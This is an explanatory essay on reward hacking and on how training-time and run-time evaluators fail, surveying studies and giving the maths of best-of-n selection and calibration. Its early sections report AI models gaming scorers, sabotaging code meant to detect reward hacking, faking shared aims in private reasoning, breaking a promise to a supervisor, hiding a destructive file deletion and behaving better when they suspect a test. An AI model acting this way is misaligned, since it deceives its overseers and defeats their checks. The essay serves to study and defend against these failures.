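*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the experiment closest to commercial practice. Reward hacking is the common name for using exploits. The researchers told a pretrained model about some exploits, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. One exploit ended the test program early with a signal that falsely indicated success. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks on which these exploits worked.

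At about the same point in training that the model learned to cheat, its behaviour worsened on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning showed it was pretending to share the developers' aims.

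The evaluator in this experiment only checked whether programs passed their tests. It never scored the model's answers about its goals or its responses to malicious users, so its scores could not have revealed these changes. Standard RLHF on chat prompts then made the model behave well in chat, but the misbehaviour persisted when the model worked as an agent.

MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the model knowledge of the exploits and chose tasks vulnerable to them. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often production training leads to such behaviour by accident, but it makes it hard to dismiss the effect as limited to small models or toy tasks.

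### A habit of aiming at the evaluator

A policy may also learn to work out what the evaluator rewards and then do that. Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a policy's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the evaluator rewards. A shorter account of the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A policy that always skips difficult tests may do so out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about the evaluator, while a reward-seeker can behave very well as long as the evaluator rewards good behaviour.

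To measure reward-seeking, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. For one copy, the documents described an evaluator that rewards some feature f, such as a certain style of writing loops in code, and developers who prefer the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. The measure is

gap = (rate of f when the evaluator rewards f and the developers don't want it) − (rate of f when the developers want f and the evaluator rewards the opposite)

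A policy that always sides with the evaluator has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always sides with the developers has a gap of −100.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the evaluator rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the evaluator rewards honesty. For a late snapshot the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

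On a set of 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the evaluator also rose overall, though the amount varied by evaluation. Preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient. The team also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. On one coding-style feature, its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less.

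Reward-seeking makes the third premise harder to avoid. Developers could solve the CoinRun problem by moving the coin in some of the training levels, because heading right and heading for the coin would then earn different scores. With a reward-seeker, new training prompts may not help. If it correctly predicts the evaluator's judgments on these prompts too, it earns the same scores as a policy that pursues the developers' goals. The two policies behave differently where the evaluator is wrong or absent, and a training-time evaluator is absent once people start using the policy.

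The o3 results have three limitations. The snapshots lacked the safety training that developers normally add before release. The documents may also have influenced behaviour in other ways, since both sets made the early snapshot break its promise less often than before. Finally, the experiments varied what a policy believes about an evaluator but did not measure behaviour without any evaluator, so bad behaviour in that case is a prediction from the results.

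Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor that checks a system in use as an evaluator. A reward-seeker that knows of such a monitor may keep behaving well as long as the monitor rewards the right things. Removing the evaluator after training could do more harm with a reward-seeker than with a policy that had learned a fixed habit.

### Exploits that weaken and training that contains them

Exploits don't always carry over to new tasks at the same rate. In the *Countdown-Code* experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of the number problems it had trained on, but on only 38% of passing HumanEval solutions and 14% of passing LeetCode solutions. The last two figures leave out solutions that failed the visible tests, so they aren't strictly comparable with the first, but the model probably did cheat less often on tasks further from its training task. In terms of the break-even example,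 g was lower than the exploit rate on familiar prompts but well above the starting policy's rate.

Some models never learned to cheat. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all, even after fine-tuning on data that contained cheating solutions. When Khalifa and colleagues removed those solutions from the data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat either, although the evaluator used in reinforcement learning was just as easy to exploit. It solved about 78% of the number problems, more than under any other condition. Whether a model learns an exploit therefore depends on what it tends to try, as well as on whether the evaluator can be exploited.

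Developers can also influence which habit a policy learns without changing any scores. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests the exploit, and remove it when people use the policy. With the instruction present, a policy that cheats only when allowed or asked to gets the same scores as one that cheats in general. If the policy learns the narrower habit, that habit won't lead it to cheat once the instruction is gone.

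In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, inoculation prompting through a one-line change to the system prompt reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated on over 99% of training tasks. In the number game, Khalifa and colleagues found that inoculation prompting nearly eliminated cheating once they removed the instruction. However, the policy solved fewer problems honestly early in training and only partly recovered. Højmark and colleagues regard the method as a partial remedy and cite work in which it still led to undesirable generalisation.

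Inoculation prompting supports the premise that scores alone don't determine the habit, since the same exploits earned the same scores but produced very different policies. But it weakens the conclusion that developers can't influence what happens on new prompts. They can choose the starting policy, clean its data and explain the task differently, all of which affect g.

### When something does reject the exploit

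The fourth premise doesn't hold for products that put a guard classifier around a trained policy. The classifier may catch an exploit its developers anticipated, but one that filters harmful content isn't designed to stop a medical answer with poor references.

Rejecting an exploit may also not be enough to stop it from spreading if other agents can see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, which worked on tasks and shared a record of their submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% also cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

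The habit then carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. This was caused by exposure during use, without further training, so exploits can carry over with run-time evaluators too. A run-time evaluator can stop an exploit from reaching the user but still leave it where other agents will find and copy it. Developers can clear a shared record, which is easier than removing a habit from a policy's weights.

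### How often the newest models cheat

Until recently, tests of commercial models seemed to support the pessimistic view. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them wouldn't admit to cheating when asked. In September, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2026) noted in its overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that agents sometimes cheat while referring in their reasoning to instructions that forbid it.

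In early December 2026, news reports said that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaging over 25 scenarios in 11 environments and running each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

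Gray Swan measured a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal gives 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

These results are a serious objection to the idea that exploits inevitably carry over from training into use. All of these companies use reinforcement learning, yet their models' cheating rates differ by a factor of nearly 80. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so low rates indicate honest behaviour on tasks the models haven't practised. OpenAI had the worst result in METR's June tests, but its November models had the best result in Gray Swan's tests. The two tests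 are too different to compare directly, but a developer can evidently produce a model that rarely cheats on unseen tasks.

It is less certain whether this extends to situations that don't resemble a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post, peralice (2026) describes an environment that tempts agents to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

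peralice calls the findings very tentative, since they come from a few days' work, and the comparison covers only one environment. But they are what one would expect from a policy that behaves better when it believes someone is measuring its behaviour. The same post reports average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a benchmark still in development, whereas Gray Swan's test had the two models level at 4.1%. A low rate on one set of unfamiliar tasks is clearly a weak guide to the rate on another.

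### A wide range of outcomes and a bad average

The argument against training-time evaluators shows at most that the scores can't predict behaviour on new prompts. For that behaviour to be worse than under run-time selection, g must also be high.

In the break-even example, the trained policy fails on 8% of all prompts if g is zero and 28% if g is one. Its scores on familiar prompts are consistent with both figures. For best-of-4, the corresponding unknown is how often the evaluator ranks exploits above good answers on novel prompts. The system fails on 4.9% of all prompts if this never happens and 16.6% if it always does.

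The range for best-of-4 is narrower because its drafts come from the starting policy. In the example, four drafts include at least one exploit 59% of the time, and on the remaining prompts even the worst evaluator has no exploit to choose. With 16 drafts, the worst-case failure rate rises to 27.2%, almost as high as for the trained policy. A developer who has to guarantee a maximum failure rate would therefore have good reason to prefer selection from a few drafts, but deciding based on the average failure rate requires an estimate of g.

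The *Countdown-Code* results allow a rough comparison of training and run-time selection on HumanEval. The original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 3% of its passing solutions, and the trained model cheated in 38%. Suppose a run-time system drew several passing solutions from the original model, each with an independent 3% chance of being a cheat, and its evaluator always picked a cheat if there was one. The system would have to draw 16 solutions to cheat as often as the trained model. With up to five solutions, it would still cheat less often than the model trained under the strongest penalty, which cheated 15% of the time.

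In that setting, using the evaluator in training did much more harm than using it at run time. But this comparison depends on a starting policy that rarely cheats on unfamiliar problems, which no run-time evaluator can guarantee. The starting policy was itself trained earlier, so there are the same reasons to doubt its behaviour on new prompts. If most of its drafts already contain exploits, choosing among a few drafts offers little protection.

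## What choosing the highest score does to a run-time evaluator's errors

The HumanEval comparison assumed the worst case, in which a run-time evaluator picks a cheat whenever one is available. Most evaluators err in both directions, scoring some drafts too high and others too low. These errors don't cancel out over many prompts, because delivering the top-scored draft favors drafts that were scored too high over those that were scored too low.

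Suppose the citation assistant writes two drafts, both with a true quality of 6, and the reward model randomly adds or subtracts one point when scoring each. Each score is right on average, but the system delivers the draft with the higher score. That score is 7 unless both drafts score 5, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 6.5. With four drafts the average is 6.875, and with 16 it is almost exactly 7. This overestimate is called the winner's curse, a term that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) takes from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

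Picking the highest-scoring draft favors drafts the evaluator has overrated, and this happens again on every new input. In training, random errors on different answers push the weights in different directions and tend to cancel out, so mainly the errors that repeat across many prompts have a lasting effect on the model's behavior. Run-time selection doesn't average out errors this way, because the system picks the top score separately for each question, from new drafts with new errors.

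### Independent errors waste selection

The size of the effect is easy to calculate when quality and error are both normally distributed. True quality q is measured relative to the average draft for the prompt and scaled to have variance 1. The score is r = q + e, where the error e is independent of q and has variance s². M is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal values, about 1.77 for n = 16.

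The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), so the top score averages M·√(1 + s²). Quality accounts for a share 1/(1 + s²) of a score's height above average, and error accounts for the rest. The delivered draft therefore has, on average,

gain in true quality = M / √(1 + s²)

overrating = M · s² / √(1 + s²)

Suppose s is 0.5 for a familiar prompt and 2 for a novel one. With 16 drafts, the gain on the familiar prompt is 1.58 and the overrating is 0.39. On the novel prompt, the gain is 0.79 and the overrating is 3.16. The top score is their sum, which averages 1.97 on the familiar prompt and 3.95 on the novel one. The scores therefore make the improvement on the nurse's question look twice as big as the improvement on an everyday question, when it is really half as big. A well-calibrated evaluator, whose stated confidence matches how often it is right, would signal this problem by reporting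 lower confidence on the novel prompt.

The novel prompt still gains from selection. As s grows, the gain shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, because an evaluator with enormous independent errors picks a draft at random, which is no worse than generating a single draft. Adding drafts increases the gain slowly, and it would take nearly 3,000 to match the familiar prompt's gain of 1.58.

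### Errors that make selection harmful

Selection does harm when the errors favour bad responses. If c is the covariance between quality and error, the gain becomes

M · (1 + c) / √(1 + 2c + s²)

This is negative when c is below −1, meaning each extra point of quality lowers the error by more than a point on average. With s = 2 and c = −1.5, best-of-16 picks an answer 0.62 points worse than the average draft. This would happen to the citation assistant if good answers about drug interactions were cautious and the reward model subtracted more for the caution than it added for the support. With s = 0.5, c can't fall below −0.5, so in this model selection is never harmful when errors are as small as those on the familiar prompt.

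The errors in the break-even example were the harmful kind. On half of the novel prompts, the evaluator overrated every exploit, so extra drafts only gave it more exploits to choose from.

Rare, very large errors are another danger, even if they are unrelated to quality. If the chance of a huge error falls off at least exponentially with its size (a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution), a higher score remains a sign of higher quality. If it falls off more slowly (a heavy-tailed distribution), an extreme score is far more likely to come from a huge error than from an extremely good answer. In that case, the true quality of the chosen draft can rise at first as n grows, then fall back to the level of a single draft.

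Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for RLHF with a penalty for drift. If the errors are light-tailed, the best policy under a weak enough penalty reaches arbitrarily high true quality. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high scores but are no better than the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues found that the tails of existing reward models were consistent with light-tailed errors, which makes this danger less pressing for now. They warn that later sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common in real-world data. Heavy tails alone can erase the benefit of selection, but quality falls below the starting policy's level only if the errors favour bad responses.

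A system with two run-time evaluators can make such errors even when both evaluators are accurate on average. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a system that draws n responses, discards those that a safety filter rejects and delivers the highest-scored of the rest. Suppose 1% of the policy's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response. The system then delivers an unsafe response at least 63% of the time when it draws 100 responses, and at least 99% of the time when it draws 500.

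The share of such responses can be arbitrarily small, and so can the average errors of the filter and the reward model. If the share is ε, drawing a number of drafts proportional to 1/ε is enough to make an unsafe answer likely. In experiments with language models, Wachi and colleagues separated the probability of drawing an unsafe response that passes the filter from the probability that it then outranks every safe one. The latter probability grew with the number of drafts and drove the increase in unsafe answers. High average accuracy on a test set therefore doesn't show that a filter is safe to combine with a large search.

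### How far selection can move the answers

Best-of-n has a built-in limit on the harm it can do. Rank every response that the starting policy might write by its score, and let u be a response's percentile on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draft is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of n drafts falls at percentile u with probability density

n · u^(n−1)

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* points out that best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the starting policy.

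Averaging the logarithm of this density over the delivered responses gives Gao and colleagues' formula for the total shift. The average of log u is −1/n, so the shift is

log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For 16 drafts this is about 1.84 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The formula is exact if no two responses have the same score, and otherwise it is an upper limit.

Neither limit depends on the evaluator's accuracy, so both hold on prompts unlike its training data. If the starting policy recommends a fatal dose in one draft out of a million, best-of-16 returns such a draft at most 16 times in a million, however badly the evaluator scores the drafts. An evaluator that ranked all the drafts backwards would return the worst of the 16, which in the normal example is 1.77 below the average draft. That is a serious loss, but the starting policy occasionally writes drafts that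 bad by itself.

A planner doesn't share this limit, because it selects many times within one answer. Suppose it builds an answer in 20 steps and keeps the highest-scored of four continuations at each step. Each step can make a continuation up to four times as likely, so the whole answer can become 4²⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely. The shift is 20 · (log 4 − 3/4), or 12.7 nats. Best-of-n would need about 900,000 complete drafts to match that, while the planner scores only 80 short continuations. An exploit that the starting policy would practically never write can become the planner's usual answer. Wachi and colleagues' results exclude tree search and other step-by-step methods for a related reason, since they require independent drafts.

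### The number of drafts at which harm begins

Even within the limit, more drafts can make answers worse. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as n increases, the average true quality from best-of-n changes direction at most once. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the peak in the third case the hacking threshold.

A simple example shows how early the threshold can come. Suppose true quality equals the score's percentile, except that the highest-scored responses are all exploits with a quality of zero. The average quality of the delivered answer depends on how large this group of exploits is:

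| Drafts | Exploits in the top 5% | Exploits in the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

If exploits fill the top 5%, four drafts are best and 16 are worse than no selection at all.

Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the threshold, HedgeTune, needs a sample of responses with both the evaluator's scores and true quality. It converts the scores to percentiles and finds the n at which one more draft would neither raise nor lower average quality. If q(u) is the average quality at percentile u, this is the n that satisfies

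∫ q(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks a draft at random but gives higher-scoring drafts a better chance. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the scores misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more drafts, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

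They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, which stood in for true quality. In some runs, they made a quarter of the labels wrong. Using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, they found the threshold in the runs where over-optimisation appeared. Where the small model's scores always conflicted with the larger model's, the best choice was to ignore them and use the starting policy.

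HedgeTune requires a measure of true quality. This is a modest requirement on familiar prompts, where developers can pay for a single round of careful labelling, but it is the main obstacle on novel prompts. In the table, a developer who tuned the system on familiar prompts would set the number of drafts to four. If exploits fill the top 20% on the nurses' questions, selecting from four drafts gives an average quality of 0.26, which is worse than the 0.32 from no selection.

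### Pessimistic selection

Developers can instead change the selection rule so that it discounts high scores. In reinforcement learning, pessimism means treating uncertainty about an option as a reason to avoid it.

Huang and colleagues derived a loss bound for best-of-n in which a larger n helps find good answers but increases exposure to the evaluator's errors, and no choice of n does both well. Even with the best n, the loss can be proportional to ε^(2/3), where ε² is the evaluator's mean squared error. The best any method can guarantee is a loss proportional to ε. Ignoring all other factors, the loss at ε = 0.05 would be 0.14 for best-of-n and 0.05 for the ideal method. At ε = 0.2, it would be 0.34 for best-of-n and 0.2 for the ideal method.

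Huang and colleagues' own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the better rate by giving the two jobs to separate settings. It delivers response y with probability close to

π₀(y | x) · max(0, [r(x, y) − λ] / β)

Here λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to one, and β sets the degree of pessimism. The method never returns responses that score below the cutoff, and it makes the others more likely in proportion to how far they exceed it, up to a factor of about R/β, where R is the highest possible quality. Drawing more drafts doesn't raise that cap, so the guarantee holds for any number of drafts. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy with best-of-n rose and then declined as the number of drafts grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy did not decline. However, the best β depends on ε and on how often the starting policy produces good answers, and developers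 are unlikely to know either for a novel prompt.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* favors measuring performance by win rate, and by that measure Huang and colleagues' worst cases for best-of-n matter less. Those cases involve rare responses with very large errors, which greatly affect average quality but hardly change which system a judge usually prefers. The paper also proposes a simpler rule than InferenceTimePessimism, which is to draw many drafts and deliver a random one from the top 1/M of scores. InferenceTimePessimism can have a far worse win rate than this rule. The rule makes no response more than about M times as likely as it was in a single draft, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of drafts grows.

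Win rate can be a useful measure for conversational answers, where a judge may care little about a rare, very bad answer. In that case, a well-tuned best-of-n is good enough. For advice on medicines, average quality is the better measure if fatal errors are weighted heavily, because a rare fatal error matters more than a slightly lower win rate.

The simpler rule stops extra drafts from doing harm but, like other protections of this kind, it doesn't respond when the evaluator itself gets worse. Suppose it always picks from the top quarter of a very large number of drafts. In the example with exploits in the top 5%, the average quality is 0.68, higher than any figure in the table. If exploits fill the top 20%, the average is 0.16, half the quality of a single draft.

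Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to make the rule respond by estimating how unfamiliar each answer is. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the policy. The network does this well on answers like those in its training data and poorly on strange ones, so its prediction error α serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The system then picks the draft with the highest

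r(x, y) − λ · α(x, y)

where λ is now the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues call the method caution, because it reverses a technique called curiosity, which rewards an agent for finding situations it predicts badly.

They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K problems, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy, and tested it on GSM8K and two unfamiliar sets. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with the best number of drafts and then with 512.

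| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

With 512 drafts to choose from on BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model's accuracy fell to almost nothing. Selection can go this badly on unfamiliar prompts when the errors favour bad answers. The penalty prevented most of this drop, but the system did best on this benchmark when it did not use the reward model. Yu and colleagues think the reward model scores surface features that usually accompany good answers, such as long explanations, when problems are much harder than those in its training data.

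On GSM8K, giving the penalty most of the weight but keeping some for the reward model worked best. The same mixture would have been a bad choice for BIG-Bench Hard, so the right λ depends on how unreliable the evaluator is, much as HedgeTune's threshold does.

Some of the improvement may also come from detecting formatting errors. In one example, the reward model alone ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and adding the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues suggest that the answer fell because it lacked the required format, which a simple rule could also have detected.

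Yu and colleagues criticise InferenceTimePessimism as too conservative. It keeps the system's answers close to the starting policy's overall, so it holds back good unfamiliar answers along with bad ones. They also note that it seldom beat best-of-n with a well-chosen number of drafts. Their own method is more selective because it penalises answers one at a time, according to features that the reward model uses. But the same criticism applies to it, though less strongly, since an excellent answer in an unusual form also produces a large prediction error.

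For the nurses' questions, the penalty could push the system towards answers that resemble everyday ones and away from precise clinical language. If the subject instead makes all the drafts look equally strange, they all receive the same penalty, and the reward model's errors still determine which one is chosen. Pessimism also can't remove unsafe responses that a safety filter has let through, though Wachi and colleagues prove that it can limit how much selection amplifies them.

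### Agents that search for high evaluations

All of these results concern drafts from a policy that isn't trying to mislead the evaluator. In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that the danger is much greater when an agent plans its actions to get a high evaluation. If the evaluator would mistakenly give some plans extremely high scores, the agent's search will favor those plans. The agent is more likely to find them if it can consider more plans and understands the evaluator better.

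Turner illustrates this with two imaginary children. One child wants to work hard at school, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. While they are young, they behave alike. As the second child gets smarter, he notices what besides hard work sways his mother's judgment, and uses it. The first child has no reason to look for such flaws. Making the mother a better judge only means the second child has to deceive her more skillfully, and Turner doubts that any evaluator can withstand an agent about as capable as itself.

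The argument doesn't apply to all run-time evaluation. Turner accepts that choosing the best of two or three plans is usually harmless, because a short list is unlikely to contain a plan with an enormous evaluation error, which agrees with the limit on best-of-n. The argument also doesn't apply to evaluators that only supply rewards during training, since training a policy on a score doesn't necessarily make it optimize for that score.

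The most serious reply is that this argument compares a flawed evaluator with a policy whose aims are flawless. Developers can get the policy's aims slightly wrong too. If they sometimes reward an agent for pictures of diamonds when they want real ones, it may learn to seek pictures, and a capable agent will pursue that aim as hard as it would have pursued a high evaluation. The evaluator doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the agent can't find its errors. On this view, the comparison depends on whether the evaluator or the policy's aims have larger errors in practice, and the argument about searching for errors doesn't settle that.

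Turner answers that the two cases differ even when everything goes to plan. An agent that wants high evaluations has a motive to deceive its evaluator, whatever the evaluator is meant to measure, while an agent with roughly the right aims has no motive to corrupt those aims. This is an advantage for training, provided that training produces an agent with roughly the right aims. The growing reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 is a reason to doubt that it will, because it makes the model resemble an agent that wants high evaluations, although no evaluator was choosing its actions at run time.

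## How reliable a run-time evaluator's confidence is on unfamiliar inputs

Best-of-n uses an evaluator's scores only to rank the drafts for one prompt. When a gate applies one cutoff to every prompt, the scores must also be comparable across prompts. Guard classifiers usually work this way, as did GopherCite when it decided whether to abstain.

An evaluator can go wrong in three separate ways. It can rank the responses to a prompt badly, give scores that mean different things on different prompts, or report a confidence that doesn't match how often it is right. Only bad rankings matter for best-of-n. Blocking, abstention and escalation to a person also need scores that developers can compare across prompts, and a developer who wants to cap the error rate needs accurate confidence too.

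### Scores that rank well but can't be compared

The usual way of fitting a reward model doesn't make its scores comparable across prompts. The fit depends only on the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so adding the same number to every score for that prompt doesn't change the fit. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) note in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that such scores have meaning only within one prompt.

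Suppose the citation assistant's reward model gives a good answer 7 and a bad one 5 on an everyday question, but 10 and 8 on a nurse's question. It ranks both pairs correctly, so best-of-n picks the good answer each time. A gate that blocks anything below 6 stops the bad everyday answer but lets through the bad answer to the nurse. In both cases the two-point gap corresponds to 88% confidence that the higher-scored answer is better than the other, but this doesn't measure whether either is good enough to send.

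In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores were comparable across prompts in a reward model trained on preferences for helpful answers. They drew 100 responses to each of ten prompts and plotted each response's score against its rank among the 100. If the scores were comparable, the points for every prompt would lie on the same line. For most prompts, the points were far from that line, by an amount that varied with the prompt. Ten prompts is a small sample, but one would expect this result from the way reward models are fitted.

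Their remedy is to replace each score with its percentile among the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. This preserves the ranking and puts all prompts on one scale, but it wouldn't help a gate, because on every prompt a tenth of the starting policy's drafts would score above 0.9, even if all of them were wrong. Balashankar and colleagues designed the scale for training, which depends on how a response compares with others to the same prompt.

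### Measuring calibration

Some evaluators report a probability that an answer is correct or safe. To test it, researchers sort the evaluator's judgments into bands by stated confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of judgments in each band:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

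Here n_b is the number of judgments in band b, and N is the total.

Suppose a verifier assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 judgments about everyday questions, and 90 are right, so its ECE is zero. It then assigns 90% confidence to each of another 100 judgments, this time about nurses' questions, but only 70 are right. Its error rate has tripled while its confidence has stayed the same. Because all the judgments fall in one confidence band, the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90|, or 20 percentage points.

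Despite such a failure, confidence can still rank judgments correctly. Suppose the verifier instead states 95% confidence in half its judgments and 85% in the rest, and on nurses' questions these are right 80% and 60% of the time. The ECE is still 20 points, but the more confident judgments are still more often right. A gate that accepts only those would reduce the error rate from 30% to 20%, though developers who trusted the stated confidence would have expected 5%.

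A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful evaluator either. An evaluator that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help separate right judgments from wrong ones. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right judgment has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (50% if confidence is assigned at random).

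### Translated prompts and responses

In 2023, LeVine and colleagues published an early test of how distribution shift affects a reward model's calibration. They had a small open reward model choose the better of two summaries, and calculated its confidence from the gap between the two summaries' scores. They then translated the prompts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German.

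| Translated | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Response shift was worse than prompt shift for both accuracy and calibration. It raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 points, while prompt shift lowered it by 3.7 points.

This is less reassuring than it looks for run-time evaluators, which mainly face prompt shift. When LeVine and colleagues replaced words in the prompts at random, accuracy and confidence fell less than expected, even with completely random prompts. The reward model seems to have scored the summaries mostly independently of the prompts. If an evaluator stays confident on a strange question because its score depends little on the question, its confidence is a poor guide to whether the score is right.

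When the summaries were lightly corrupted, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence. With heavy corruption, its confidence also fell, enough that the model was better calibrated than on clean text. The model was therefore most overconfident about responses that were only slightly corrupted. These results come from one small, old model that was poorly calibrated before any shift in its inputs, so later measurements are a better guide to how large these effects are.

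### Harder problems

A process reward model scores the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. Like a value function's output, its score can be read as the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, checked these estimates by having the policy finish each partial solution many times and counting the correct answers. They used MATH500, a set similar to the evaluator's training data, and harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

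The evaluator's estimates were usually too high, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher on AIME for five of the six policies. For R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, the ECE rose from 11 points to 51. The exception was the weakest policy, whose ECE fell from 28 points to 24.

The consequences show up when a system uses the estimate to decide how many drafts to write. If each draft succeeds independently with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

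n = log(0.01) / log(1 − p)

The system writes 2 drafts when the evaluator's confidence p is 0.9 and 21 when it is 0.2. On AIME, the uncalibrated evaluator was so overconfident that the system wrote an average of about 1.25 drafts per problem, of the 64 allowed. R1-Qwen-7B solved 14% of the problems this way, the same as with one draft and no evaluator, while best-of-64 solved 27%. These percentages are rough because there are only 60 problems, but the evaluator's overconfidence clearly made the system stop too early.

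Park and colleagues then retrained the evaluator's final layer on 500 questions from the MATH training set. This reduced the ECE on AIME to between 0.4 and 10 points, so calibration learned on familiar problems can carry over to harder ones. Simpler methods, which rescale every score the same way, generally failed on AIME. Even after retraining, the error was 13 to 40 points when each confidence band was weighted equally. Most AIME attempts fail, so the worst remaining errors are probably in the rarely used high-confidence bands, which contain the attempts a gate lets through. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) improved calibration with a different method, but mainly for evaluators that already ranked answers well.

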